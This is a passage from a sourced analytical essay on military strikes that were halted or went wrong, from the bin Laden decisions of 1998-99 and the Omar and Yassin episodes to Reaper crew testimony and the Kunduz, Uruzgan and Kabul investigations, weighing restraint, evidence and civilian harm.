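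On 20 December, intelligence indicated that he would spend the night in part of the governor's residence in Kandahar. Gary Schroen, the CIA's lead officer in the field, advised his superiors to "hit him tonight". The cabinet-level officials responsible for national security, known as the principals, held an urgent teleconference.

Anthony Zinni, the Marine general who headed US Central Command, predicted that missiles would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders and might damage a nearby mosque. The senior intelligence officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff estimated half as many casualties and expected no damage to the mosque. The commission did not explain the difference. Both figures combine dead and wounded.

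The principals decided not to recommend a strike to President Bill Clinton, but later gave different reasons. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wrote a few weeks afterwards that they had given the intelligence no better than an even chance of being right and had feared that about 300 people might be killed or injured. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, remembered doubts about the source and concern about the mosque. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit remembered Tenet telling him that the military was worried because hours had passed since the last sighting, and that this had persuaded everyone. Clarke's account is probably the best guide because he wrote it down soonest. It suggests that doubt about the intelligence and concern for civilians both influenced the decision, though the record does not show whether either alone would have been enough.

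Clinton described the episode in moral terms on 10 September 2001, hours before the attacks. He told a business audience in Melbourne that he could have killed bin Laden, but only by destroying Kandahar and killing 300 innocent women and children, which would have made him no better than bin Laden. Sky News Australia broadcast a recording in 2014. The remark is better evidence than anything he said later, because he could not have been excusing himself for an attack that had not happened yet. But he was recalling events from almost three years earlier, and he had turned Clarke's 300 killed or injured into 300 dead. His advisers had also never asked him to approve the strike, so he may have been claiming their decision as his own.

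The officers who wanted to attack were angry at the time, not just in hindsight. The head of the bin Laden unit wrote to Schroen that he had been unable to sleep and was sure they would regret not acting. He pointed out that the same principals had not shown similar concern about bombing Muslims in Iraq, where an American and British air campaign had begun four days earlier.

### The hunting camp and the "fat pitch"

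By early February 1999 the tribesmen were reporting that bin Laden was staying beside a desert hunting camp south of Kandahar, where missiles would endanger fewer bystanders than in a city. The camp's guests came from the United Arab Emirates, and an official Emirati aircraft was parked nearby. The CIA could not determine exactly where bin Laden slept, but its informants expected him to keep visiting the Emiratis until mid-morning on 11 February. The military therefore prepared to strike the main camp, which meant hitting his hosts as well.

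It did not fire, and by 12 February bin Laden had apparently left. CIA and defence officials told the 9/11 Commission that policymakers had feared killing an Emirati prince or other senior officials. Clarke said that the intelligence was dubious and that the CIA seemed to be proposing an attack on America's best counterterrorism ally in the Gulf. Schroen considered the reports very reliable and still thought years later that the United States had lost a chance to kill bin Laden. The Emiratis may well have been civilians, but the officials recalled worrying about their rank and nationality, so diplomatic concerns explain this halt better than moral ones.

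The third opportunity came in May, again in Kandahar, and the commission judged it probably the best. Over five days and nights the CIA received detailed reports of bin Laden's movements from several sources. A senior military officer called the opportunity "a fat pitch, a home run" and told the commission that he knew nobody at the Pentagon or the CIA who considered it a bad gamble.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of who stopped this strike, and it is hard to find one who admits to having done so. CIA managers told their staff that the military doubted the intelligence and worried about civilian casualties. The officer who had expected the strike to succeed said that the Pentagon was willing to fire, and that the decisive factor was Tenet's view that the intelligence had a fifty-fifty chance of being right. Tenet told the commission that he remembered only a single uncorroborated source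 and some risk to civilians. He had apparently been out of town for the crucial meeting, and his deputy recalled presenting the intelligence favourably. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, said that the decision in all such cases had been Tenet's. The commission gives no casualty estimate for this strike.

Earlier that month, American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty intelligence, and the CIA was under fierce criticism for it. This may have made officials more cautious about the evidence. Doubt about the facts was most likely the main reason for the halt in May, and civilian risk a secondary one.

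In June, Berger recorded several such concerns in a note about a possible attack on Tarnak Farms, bin Laden's compound outside Kandahar. He wrote that seven to eleven families lived there, which could mean 60 to 65 casualties, and that the attack might have only a "slight impact" on bin Laden. He added, "if he responds, we're blamed." After that summer, the principals did not actively consider a missile strike on bin Laden again before the attacks of 2001.

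### Mullah Omar, October 2001

On the night of 7 October 2001, the CIA was flying a Predator drone over Kandahar from its headquarters in Virginia. The drone was armed, so it could be used to watch a man and shoot at him within seconds. Richard Whittle's account, reposted by Strategic Study India (2014), describes it circling Omar's compound for two hours while planners decided against bombing for fear of killing innocent people. A convoy then left the compound, and the drone followed it.

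The man they took for Omar went into another building. David Deptula, who was helping to run the air war from Saudi Arabia, had F-16s with 1,000-pound bombs about twenty miles away and wanted them to strike the building. In *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Woods, 2015), he put the probability that the man was Omar at 98 per cent. Instead someone told the Predator's crew to fire at a vehicle outside. The missile killed several bodyguards, and Omar and his staff ran out and escaped.

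Seymour Hersh broke the story in The New Yorker within days, citing unnamed officials. According to The Independent's report of his account, General Tommy Franks, Zinni's successor at Central Command, cited a legal obstacle to bombing the building. Dawn's *US missed chance to kill Omar* (2001) repeats Hersh's claim that the failure had Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, "kicking a lot of glass and breaking doors". Deptula told Woods it was still uncertain who had given the order to fire. Franks wrote that Central Command, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA had all been involved.

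Fear for civilians probably stopped the attack on the compound. The reasons for sparing the second building are less clear, and nobody has described anyone looking at it and feeling that bombing it would be wrong. Deptula's anger is understandable, but he was also the officer whose aircraft Central Command had chosen not to use. Restraint contributed to the escape, but so did the missile fired at the vehicle, which alerted everyone indoors. If the drone crew had not fired, it could have kept watching the door.

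The United States never managed to strike at Omar again, and he died of natural causes in 2013, according to The Dispatch's *How the U.S. Drone Warfare Program Evolved Over Two Decades*. The Taliban lost Kandahar two months after he escaped. He remained the head of the insurgency that followed, but we can only guess how much shorter or milder it would have been without him.

### A smaller bomb for Hamas

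On 6 September 2003 Israeli drones filmed the leaders of Hamas arriving at a house in Gaza City, among them the movement's founder Ahmed Yassin, the political leader Ismail Haniyeh and the bomb-maker Mohammed Deif. Less than three weeks earlier a suicide bomber had killed 22 people in Jerusalem, and Hamas had claimed the attack. Katz, in The Jerusalem Post in 2007, quoted a senior defence official who called the meeting a rare opportunity to deal Hamas "a fatal blow in one shot".

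Avi Dichter, the head of the internal security service, Shin Bet, pressed for the strike. Moshe Ya'alon, the military chief of staff, feared a repeat of the disaster of July 2002, when an F-16 attacked an apartment building in Gaza to kill the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh. That attack killed Shehadeh and thirteen civilians, at least eight of them children, according to Human Rights Watch (2002). Laura Blumenfeld of The Washington Post made the argument between Ya'alon and Dichter widely known in 2006.

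The two sides compromised on a 250-kilogram bomb aimed at the top floor, where intelligence had placed the meeting. Harel and Regular (2003) reported in Haaretz, in *Hamas's Yassin Survives Gaza Strike*, that Israeli security sources said a lighter bomb would not bring down the whole building. The bomb destroyed the top floor, but the leaders were at the bottom of the house. Yassin escaped with light injuries and was receiving visitors at home the next day. *Hamas leader, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, survives Israeli assassination attempt* (Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, 2003) reports that the blast also wounded at least a dozen other people, six of them children.

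This was a partial halt, since Israel withheld the heavy bomb but dropped the light one. Ya'alon's reason was the risk to civilians, and he still remembered the political damage from the Shehadeh strike. He also considered something like moral intuition. In a talk summarised by The Washington Institute in 2005, he described a "mirror" test, in which the person responsible for an operation asks whether it meets his own ethical standards.

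The bomb was the right size for a meeting on the top floor. A bomb big enough to flatten the building would have worked even if the planners' intelligence about the floor was wrong, but it would have put anyone else in the house and the neighbours in greater danger.

The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights reported that Yassin and Haniyeh were on their way out when the bomb exploded, so even a heavier one might not have killed them. Four days later Israel dropped a half-ton bomb on the home of another Hamas leader, Mahmoud Zahar. It levelled the house and killed his son, a bodyguard and a third person, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies (2003). Zahar, who witnesses said was in the garden, had only a light leg wound (*Hamas leader survives Israeli airstrike*, Mail & Guardian, 2003).

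### Did restraint cost more lives than it saved?

Ya'alon, who had argued for restraint, acknowledged in the same talk that when Israel declined to attack because of civilians, this often led to more terrorist attacks and more Israeli deaths. He described the immediate fight as a calculation of lives lost against lives saved. By that calculation, the decisions to call off strikes on bin Laden look terrible. The highest estimate for a strike on Kandahar in December 1998 was 300 people killed or injured, and al-Qaeda killed about ten times as many on September 11, 2001.

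The comparison assumes that the missiles would have killed bin Laden. Later intelligence indicated that in December he had unexpectedly left his room before they would have arrived. If so, the strike would have caused the casualties that Zinni predicted, or half that number, and left bin Laden alive to plan the attacks of 2001.

Officials knew only that bin Laden might leave. Clarke remembered the principals thinking that the intelligence had an even chance of being right. Suppose that when it was right, missiles would kill bin Laden half the time, which is an invented figure but hardly a pessimistic one after the failure in August. Each strike would then have a one in four chance of killing him, so the United States would need four such strikes on average to kill him once. At Zinni's estimate, those four would kill or wound more than 800 bystanders.

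Campaigns to kill particular individuals have killed many other people. Reprieve, a British human rights group, counted more than 1,100 people killed by American drones between 2004 and 2014 in the hunt for 41 men, a figure quoted by The American Prospect. That is about 27 deaths for each man. Reprieve is an advocacy group and chose men whom the United States had reportedly tried to kill more than once. Its figure therefore can't be taken as a typical failure rate, but it shows how quickly the toll grows when the first attempt misses.

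The critics' argument also depends on bin Laden's death stopping the plot, and they have a stronger case here than they do about the missiles. A later chapter of the commission's report dates his approval of the plan to late 1998 or early 1999, and he then selected hijackers himself. His death in December 1998 or even in May 1999 might well have ended the plot. But Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had proposed the plan, would still have been alive, and al-Qaeda would have had a new motive for revenge.

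A strike could have caused other harm too. Zinni worried that Pakistan might mistake American missiles for Indian ones, and by late May 1999 the two countries, both newly armed with nuclear weapons, were fighting in Kashmir. In *Israel's Lessons for Fighting Terrorists and Their Implications for the United States*, Dichter and Byman (2006) warned that an American targeted killing that went wrong could be disastrous if it alienated the allies who arrest suspects. Dichter had himself pressed for the strike in Gaza. He and Byman accepted that openness about targeting rules could lead to restraint and missed opportunities, but thought a policy that a country could sustain was worth those drawbacks.

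None of this justifies every halt. The evidence in May 1999 was better than it had been the previous December, and bin Laden stayed around Kandahar for days. If the officer's description is fair, a strike then had a reasonable chance of killing him, and the decision not to fire is the one described here that most likely led to more deaths than it prevented.

### Outcome and information

People judge these decisions either by who lived and who died or by whether the decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, and they often switch between these standards without noticing. The law of proportionality uses the second standard.

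The commission used both standards. It quoted Berger's remark that officials in 1998 were looking forward through a muddy windshield, not back through a clean rear-view mirror, which is a plea to judge them on the information they had. But when it defended the caution of May 1999, it judged by outcome, noting that events appeared to have vindicated the principals' wariness in December because bin Laden had left his room. His departure was luck, and the principals would have made the same decision for the same reasons if he had stayed.

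The Joint Staff's deputy director for operations was more consistent. Although he knew from later intelligence that the missiles would probably have missed, he told the commission that "it was a shot we should have taken". He may have given too little weight to the people around the governor's house, but he did not judge the decision by whether the strike would have worked.

Judging a decision by what was known at the time does not always favour the person who held back. The principals could not have foreseen 11 September, but they had plenty of warning that bin Laden would kill again. CIA planners wrote in early 1998 that he would attack American interests sooner or later, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction. Two days before the December teleconference, Tenet sent the president a memo about attacks that might come within days. Officials had to weigh a large but uncertain future loss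 against a smaller and much more immediate one. I don't think either choice in December was plainly unreasonable. The case for firing was stronger in May, both on the fuller reports available then and in hindsight.

Both men's positions in the Gaza dispute were reasonable by the same standard. Dichter had good reason to think the chance would not come again, and Ya'alon had good reason to think, from the Shehadeh strike fourteen months earlier, that a heavy bomb in a crowded district would kill children. Hamas's leaders survived because of a mistake about which floor they were on.

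### Who gets counted

Bin Laden's actions after May 1999 are well documented, and the names of those killed in the September 11 attacks are inscribed on a memorial in New York. The people near the governor's residence in Kandahar who would have died in a strike appear in the record only as two estimates, one double the other, and a third that Clarke recalled. Nobody can list the people whom that halt saved, and the same is true of the men at the Iranian sites that Trump spared in 2019.

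Strikes that go ahead distort the record in the opposite direction. Investigators could count the children who died with Shehadeh, but nobody can identify any Israelis who are alive because he was killed. Whether officials strike or halt, only the victims of the decision they took are visible, because the victims of the alternative are hypothetical.

The benefit of a halt, however, is complete within hours, while the harm can keep growing for as long as the target lives. Israel killed Yassin in 2004, and someone assessing the decision to use the small bomb that year might have thought the harm modest, but Deif and Haniyeh were still alive. Haniyeh became prime minister of the Palestinian Authority and later the political head of Hamas, and Israel regards Deif as a principal planner of the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Israel killed both men in July 2024. By then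 the compromise of 2003 looked far more damaging than it had when Katz wrote about it, although the information available to Ya'alon in 2003 was the same.

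## Accounts from aircrew, drone crews and soldiers

The officials who spared bin Laden worked from estimates of how many people might die. Drone crews and soldiers often see the people a strike might kill, sometimes for days, and may hold fire because of a detail that no estimate includes. Their accounts are harder to check than a cabinet diary because outsiders rarely see the mission logs or the full video.

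### British Reaper crews

Peter Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth and former Royal Air Force (RAF) chaplain, collected many such accounts for his 2018 book *Reaper Force*. The Reaper is a large armed drone, which the RAF has flown over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from cabins in Nevada and Lincolnshire. The pilot flies the drone and fires its weapons, the sensor operator aims the camera and the laser, and the mission intelligence coordinator checks that the crew is watching the right person. Lee sat behind crews while they killed people. He told Brookman-Byrne (2020), in *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies*, that he also interviewed 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones and 24 spouses and partners.

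When a Reaper supports troops, a controller on the ground clears the pilot to fire. Chapa (2018), a US Air Force pilot, points out in *Inside Britain's Reaper Force* that this clearance is not an order, and compares the arrangement to a nuclear silo that needs two keys, because the pilot must separately consent to release the weapon.

A crew member whom Lee calls Josh described using this power in Afghanistan. An armed man came out of a compound as friendly troops approached, in an area where the Taliban had been attacking them for days. The crew had every approval it needed, but to Josh "the tiny details weren't right", and the crew would not fire. The controller told them over the radio, "Brothers are going to die because of you." The pilot insisted that the man was a farmer in the wrong place at the wrong time. Chapa calls this moral courage, which is fair, but the crew held fire because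 it doubted that the man was a Taliban fighter. Josh did not claim that killing a Taliban fighter would have been wrong.

In another Afghan case, a wanted man got on a motorcycle with something on his back. Russell writes in *#BookReview* that the crew and the controller both believed the target was valid, but an acting sergeant outside the crew objected because she thought the object was a child. Coyle writes in *The inside story of Britain's drone wars* that she called the abort seconds before launch. While her colleagues were still questioning the order, the rider stopped and took off his backpack, and a toddler came out of it. Russell and Coyle were reviewing the same book, but Coyle describes her as a member of the crew and says the crew was divided about the object.

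This halt, too, depended on recognising a fact, that a toddler was present. British crews worked under a policy of zero civilian casualties, which Lee describes as "almost an obsession", so once they knew about the toddler, they had reason to stop under the policy as well as on grounds of conscience.

Lee writes in *The Distance Paradox* that two interviewees reached a point where they could no longer kill anyone, even an identified enemy in an authorised strike. One, a sensor operator called Jake, remembered having to choose between two men because one missile could not hit both. He asked himself what right he had to decide which man would live to have grandchildren. Lee told Brookman-Byrne that Jake could not carry out lethal strikes again after his first shot blew off a Taliban fighter's lower leg. Of all the Reaper accounts, Jake's comes closest to moral intuition, since better intelligence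 or higher approval would not have changed his mind. But his objection concerned enemy fighters, not civilians, and he described a lasting inability to kill rather than a particular strike that he stopped.

Holding fire could also leave the enemy free to attack. Chapa describes a crew that watched snipers shoot at troops through a hole in a wall and then go back indoors. Under the British rules, the crew had to see hostile activity to identify the men as enemies, and the identification lapsed whenever they went inside. The crew practically begged the ground commander for clearance, but he kept to the rules. By the end, a helicopter was evacuating a British soldier with a gunshot wound. On 26 December 2014, another crew asked to destroy an armoured vehicle that Islamic State had probably captured. It did not get permission, and then had to watch the aftermath of an attack in which the group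 used the vehicle.

A refusal does not always protect the person being targeted. Russell mentions a British controller who could not get a Reaper crew to launch a missile and called for an Apache helicopter instead.

### Steering a missile away after launch

Reaper crews can stop a strike even after firing. Lee told Brookman-Byrne that they have the authority to do so if, for example, a civilian walks or drives towards the point of impact. Mason writes in a review of the book *Reaper Force* that crews plan every attack with this option in mind.

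The technique is the same as for a laser-guided bomb. Before launch, the crew picks a safe area that is close enough for the missile to reach and far enough from people that the explosion would harm nobody. The pilot then fires the missile, usually a 100-pound laser-guided Hellfire, and the sensor operator keeps the laser on the target. Lee watched one missile fly for half a minute, and Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-1 airstrike stops car bomb* records 25 seconds for a shot from an American Predator. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 350 metres in 25 seconds, so a family can drive into the blast from a street that was off the screen at launch.

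If somebody calls an abort, the sensor operator moves the laser spot to the safe area, smoothly enough for the missile to keep tracking it, and holds it there until the missile hits the ground. If the operator just switched off the laser, the missile might come down anywhere near the original target.

This works only while the missile has time to turn. If it accelerates sideways at a steady rate *a* for *t* seconds, it shifts its point of impact by roughly ½*at*². In an invented example, the safe area is 100 metres from the target. With five seconds left, the missile needs a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a little less than gravity. With two seconds left it needs 50, about five times gravity, and with one second left it needs 200, about twenty times. If it takes people three seconds to say "abort", hear it and move the laser, a warning five seconds before impact leaves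 only two for the turn. In practice, the latest moment to start the turn depends on the missile's speed, height and angle.

Even light cloud can also defeat the method by disrupting the laser, as Lee explained in an article republished by FlaglerLive, and a person may wander into the safe area. Chapa credits crews with the mental agility to move a weapon to a safe place in the final moments of flight. Neither he nor Lee, in the interview, says how many missiles crews diverted.

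### Israeli footage of aborted strikes

The Israeli military has been publishing videos of strikes it called off since at least 2014. That July it released footage of what it said were three aborted strikes in Gaza. Reuters, in a report that ran in The Jerusalem Post as *IDF releases video of aborted Gaza strikes to prevent civilian casualties*, wrote only that the voices over the footage appeared to be radio traffic.

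The Algemeiner's *IDF Releases Video Showing Pilot Aborting Air Strike After Spotting Children* (2021) describes a clip from May 2021 in which a controller tells a pilot that there are children at the targeted building. The pilot replies that they are moving too fast to be children, but the controller stops the strike, and only then does the pilot make out "a big one and a few little ones". The IDF's own page, *Fighting a terrorist organization that operates within civilian areas isn’t easy*, credits the pilots with calling off the strike, although on the recording the controller stops it while the pilot is still unconvinced.

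In August 2022 the Israeli military planned a strike on Khaled Mansour, who commanded Islamic Jihad's forces in southern Gaza. An officer saw children running among the trees near the house where Mansour was staying, and another officer aborted the mission. Children caused two more delays, according to The Times of Israel's *Video shows IDF delaying strike on PIJ commander due to kids playing*. The military told Ynet that it attacked successfully once the children had gone. Mansour was killed despite the delays, but Palestinian accounts at the time said the strike also killed civilians, including a child.

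A video from May 2023 shows what looks like a rocket launch site one minute before a strike. A voice reports a child forty metres away and calls a halt, according to All Israel News' *Facing accusations for civilian deaths, IDF documents measures taken*. By then the Israeli military had carried out 158 airstrikes in about three days of fighting. It said it had delayed or cancelled others, but The Jerusalem Post's *IDF calls off airstrike to avoid hitting Palestinian children* does not give the number.

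The Israeli military chose which recordings to release and when. Siegal's *IDF pilot suspects children in vicinity, calls off airstrike* reports that the military published the 2021 video in response to allegations that it was striking Gaza indiscriminately. An armed force facing that accusation has no reason to publish a clip in which nobody notices the children, or in which a superior overrules the person who does. If the recordings are authentic, they prove that Israeli crews and controllers sometimes call off strikes, and they are useful evidence of how those involved discuss the decision, but they cannot show how often this happens.

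British officials also choose which footage to release. In September 2017 the Ministry of Defence released a clip of a Reaper strike on an Islamic State sniper who was guarding a public execution. Lee had watched the full recording with the pilot. In a lecture described in Drone Wars UK's *Watching, Killing* (2017), he criticised the public version as grainy, edited and without context. The clip did not convey how easily a change in the wind could have sent the missile into the crowd.

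### The girl with the goats

In 2004 Paul Scharre was with a team of US Army Rangers on a mountaintop on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. They had moved into position in the dark, but a farmer spotted them early in the morning. Scharre told Freethink that they were ready for fighters to attack, but a girl of about five or six came out of the village with two goats. She circled the team, glancing at them often, and radioed their position to the Taliban. Fighters arrived after she had left, and the Rangers fought them before having to withdraw.

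Scharre (2018) writes in *Army of None* that nobody on the team had suggested shooting the girl. He believes the law would have allowed it because, as Drone Wars UK's *Book review* summarises the rule, anyone who takes part in hostilities is a lawful target at any age.

This is the clearest example of moral intuition among these accounts, although nobody had planned to attack the girl, so there was no strike to call off. Her reports put the Rangers' lives at risk, and Scharre does not describe them doubting what she was doing or believing that a rule forbade them to shoot. If he is right about the law, they showed more mercy than it requires.

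Scharre later helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He uses the story to argue that a machine built only to obey the laws of war would have killed the girl. He has retold it in public, including in a lecture covered by Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. He published it fourteen years after the event, and it suits his argument well. That is no reason to think he invented it, but people tend to make a story neater as they retell it.

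### Artillery and the most recent wars

Captain Anthony Clarke, an artillery officer, became famous for stopping a bombardment to save a painting. In 1944 his guns were supposed to shell the Tuscan town of Sansepolcro in case German troops were still there. Looking down on the town, he remembered that the writer Aldous Huxley had called Piero della Francesca's *Resurrection*, a fresco there, the best picture in the world, and he told his men to cease fire. Country Life's *How 'the best picture in the world' was saved from destruction* recounts the story. Clarke risked a court martial, according to The Independent's *The greatest picture in the world*, and the town later named a street after him.

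The Germans had already left, though Clarke did not know it. His diaries lay in a suitcase in Cape Town until 2011, according to Art in Society's *How one man saved the greatest picture in the world*. They are still a better source than a late interview. The halt must have spared townspeople too, but that is not why he is remembered. Unlike the gunner behind a ridge, he could see the town and had the authority to stop the guns.

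None of these accounts comes from an artillery observer or battery commander who cancelled scheduled fires to protect civilians, and none is a soldier's first-hand account from Ukraine, from Gaza since October 2023 or from the 2026 Iran war. Soldiers who are still serving have good reason to keep quiet about resisting an order, so official clips are likely to appear before candid testimony. Gunners in eastern Ukraine may not behave like Reaper crews in Lincolnshire, who have more time and are not under fire.

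### What helped people to speak up

Almost everyone who held fire in these accounts could see the person at risk. A Reaper pilot told Lee that a crew may watch a man for weeks, learning when he eats and seeing him play with his children. Lee calls this the distance paradox because crews are thousands of miles from their targets but see them about as closely as First World War pilots saw theirs.

A close view can also make people more willing to shoot. Chapa cites research by Joseph Campo, a US Air Force colonel, which found that drone crews felt their strongest emotional connection to friendly troops on the ground, whom they had never met. A crew watching those troops come under fire may want to shoot sooner. The camera cannot show people under roofs and trees or inside vehicles. In 2011 a British Reaper crew attacked vehicles carrying explosives and killed four civilians it did not know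 were inside.

Calling off a strike is easier when there is time to try again later. A Reaper can stay in the air for up to twenty hours, so its crew can often let a motorcyclist go and find him again. The Israeli military could postpone the strike on Mansour repeatedly for much the same reason. Josh's crew did not have that time, because the troops were already walking towards the armed man.

Reaper crews were also allowed to refuse strikes. A crew that overlooked a passing civilian could expect an immediate investigation and retraining, according to Mason, and anyone in the chain of command who was watching could withdraw permission to fire. Lee believes this caution sets British crews apart from American ones, but Chapa, who has served with the Americans, thinks the stereotype of them is wrong.

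Refusing a strike can be hard even when crew members are allowed to. One crew member, Ross, told Lee that the strikes that caused him trouble were the ones that did not happen, because the adrenaline had built up and the threat was still there.

In both the backpack case and the 2021 video, someone other than the person about to fire recognised a child. Someone busy aiming may have little attention left for anything else, so a second observer is valuable, provided that even a junior one can stop the strike. The sergeant in the backpack case held only acting rank and had just qualified for the job. Russell takes her intervention as a sign of a healthy culture. It helped that she could call an abort at once and argue about it afterwards.

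These accounts don't prove that people call off strikes because they can see the target, have time, are allowed to refuse or have an alert colleague. Every Reaper crew has a camera and the right to refuse, including the crews that fired. To measure the effect of any one of these factors, a researcher would have to compare Reaper crews with similar crews who lacked it.

### Why no rate of halts follows

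Chapa notes that Lee asked crews about their most memorable experiences rather than a typical day, and Mason objects that Lee often imposes his own feelings on what they told him. The interviewees were volunteers and made up a small proportion of the force. None told Lee they would take back a strike. Lee suggests that the right to refuse a shot may explain this, but people with serious regrets may not have volunteered.

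Lee was also close to the people he studied. Geographical Imaginations' *The Grim Reaper* attributes much of his access to the security clearance he had held as an RAF chaplain. He describes himself as a cautious advocate of military drones. According to the University of Portsmouth, he has taught ethics to 80 per cent of the RAF's Reaper crew members and designed their mandatory ethics training. Some of them may have told him what they thought an ethics teacher wanted to hear.

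Lee's university approved his research in October 2015, and the Ministry of Defence's ethics committee approved it in July 2016. Those approvals covered the research protocol and do not show whether the ministry also vetted the finished book. Even so, the serving crews were discussing ongoing operations with a researcher whom their employer had admitted. He gave them pseudonyms, which made it safer for them to admit doubts but harder for others to check their stories. Scharre had worked at the Pentagon, and former officials with security clearances generally have to submit their books for review before publication. In the Israeli case, the armed force itself published the account.

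Memory also makes these accounts less reliable. The day after the September 11 attacks, the psychologists Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin asked students how they had heard the news, and they asked again up to 32 weeks later. The students' memories of hearing the news had become as inconsistent as their memories of an ordinary event, but the students were still much more confident in them. A crew member who remembers a strike vividly may be wrong about who spoke first. People are also more likely to retell a halt that turned out to be right, as in Ivry's case.

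The published figures give little indication of how often crews halt strikes. Lee estimates that crews may fire only once for every five or six times that the pilot starts seeking authorisation for a strike. The remaining 80 per cent or more are not all halts, because they include cases in which the targeted men walked indoors, commanders turned down the request or troops no longer needed the strike.

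Mason reports that Reapers flew 3,080 missions over Iraq and Syria between August 2014 and December 2018 and released 964 weapons. At least 2,116 of those missions, or 69 per cent, therefore ended without releasing one, but on many of them the crew may only have been watching. Calculating how often strikes were called off would require a record of every strike that crews began and the true reason each one ended.

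## Investigations of strikes that nobody stopped

Armed forces publish little about the strikes they halt, but when a strike kills the wrong people, they sometimes reconstruct it minute by minute. Investigators can question everyone involved, replay the video and compare what people remember with what the equipment recorded, so an inquiry is usually better evidence than a memoir for what people knew before they fired. However, many investigators belong to the force they are investigating. Inquiries also cover only strikes that ended badly, so they can show how a human check failed but not how often such checks fail.

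### One informant at Kunduz

On 3 September 2009 Taliban fighters in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base, and the fighters enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), a surveillance aircraft found the tankers at about a quarter past midnight, and its video showed several vehicles and many people. An informant told the base that only insurgents were there.

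The aircraft ran low on fuel and left. When a German sergeant asked for a replacement, NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan said it could provide one only if troops were in contact with the enemy. The base commander, Colonel Georg Klein, declared that they were, although they were not. Two American F-15s arrived at about 1.10. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers first, to scatter the people around them. Klein refused, and at 1.49 the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs.

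The bombs killed two sons of Abdul Hanan, a villager, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established how many other people died. *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, Rešlová's selection of extracts from the judgment, includes several incompatible counts. An Afghan government commission found 99 dead, 30 of them civilians, while United Nations staff listed 109 possible dead and 33 injured. Germany's federal prosecutor thought the strike had probably killed or injured about fifty people, most of them Taliban, but Germany paid the families of 91 dead. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin that supported Hanan's case, says the strike killed or injured more than 100 people, mainly civilians.

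The prosecutor closed the criminal case against Klein in April 2010. Klein's staff had checked at least seven times with the informant, who had given reliable information a few days earlier. It was the middle of the night during Ramadan, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. Klein had chosen the smallest bombs available, although the pilots recommended heavier ones. The prosecutor added that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of proportion to the military advantage. Hanan complained to the European Court, which ruled in 2021 that Germany had investigated the strike adequately. The court did not have to decide whether the strike itself was lawful.

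All seven calls were to the same informant, so if he was mistaken about the crowd, he would probably be mistaken every time. The video matched his account of the tankers and vehicles, but it could not show who was a fighter, because the Taliban dressed like everyone else. The low pass would have given both the villagers and the fighters a chance to run. Because the prosecutor accepted killing the fighters as a legitimate aim of the strike, he thought Klein could do without a warning. If Klein had wanted only to destroy the fuel, a warning would hardly have hindered him, because the tankers could not move.

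### Two children in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team landed in western Uruzgan, in central Afghanistan, with Afghan soldiers and police. They received intelligence that fighters were about to attack, and a Predator drone spotted two vehicles driving towards them. A third vehicle joined later. The drone's crew, in Nevada, watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about twelve kilometres from the team, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US Navy.

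Image analysts in Florida, whom the Air Force calls screeners, were watching the same video. They could type messages to the Predator crew but had no direct link to the troops in Afghanistan. Geographical Imaginations' *Post-Atomic Eyes* recounts that their commander thought the situation serious enough to take the unusual step of putting two people in each position. More people were now looking for mistakes, but they still had to report through the crew.

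Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the investigation file on how the crew handled the screeners' reports. The pilot was already annoyed with the screeners and had asked why they were so quick to report children but not a rifle. At 5.38 the screeners typed that "two children are at the red SUV". The crew member who read this aloud added that he had not seen two children. The pilot then told the air controller with the troops that the screeners had reported a possible rifle and "two possible children". He later told the chief investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, that the crew called something "possible" when it was unsure of a screener's report.

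CNA writes that the ground force did not know that analysts had reported children to the crew. The radio call contradicts this, since the controller did receive a weaker form of the warning. Even a possible child was a good reason to wait, because the vehicles were twelve kilometres away and the crew had seen only a possible rifle.

Helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at individual people. The pilots quickly stopped the attack when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. By then it had killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The published findings do not say that anyone wanted to kill families. People who would refuse to kill a child can still kill one if they do not believe a child is there, because nothing prompts their moral intuition.

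McHale found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the vehicles were not an attacking force. *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) quotes him describing the crew's reporting as "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for failing to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles posed no threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces there, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

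### Confirmation bias in Kabul

McHale credited the ground commander in Uruzgan with patience for waiting several hours. But waiting can achieve little if everyone has already decided what they are looking at, as a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 showed. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. American forces had intelligence that Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla in another attack, and they followed one around the city for about eight hours.

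The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The watchers interpreted his stops and the things he loaded into the car as preparations for a bombing. When he drove into the courtyard of his home, they fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements that day.

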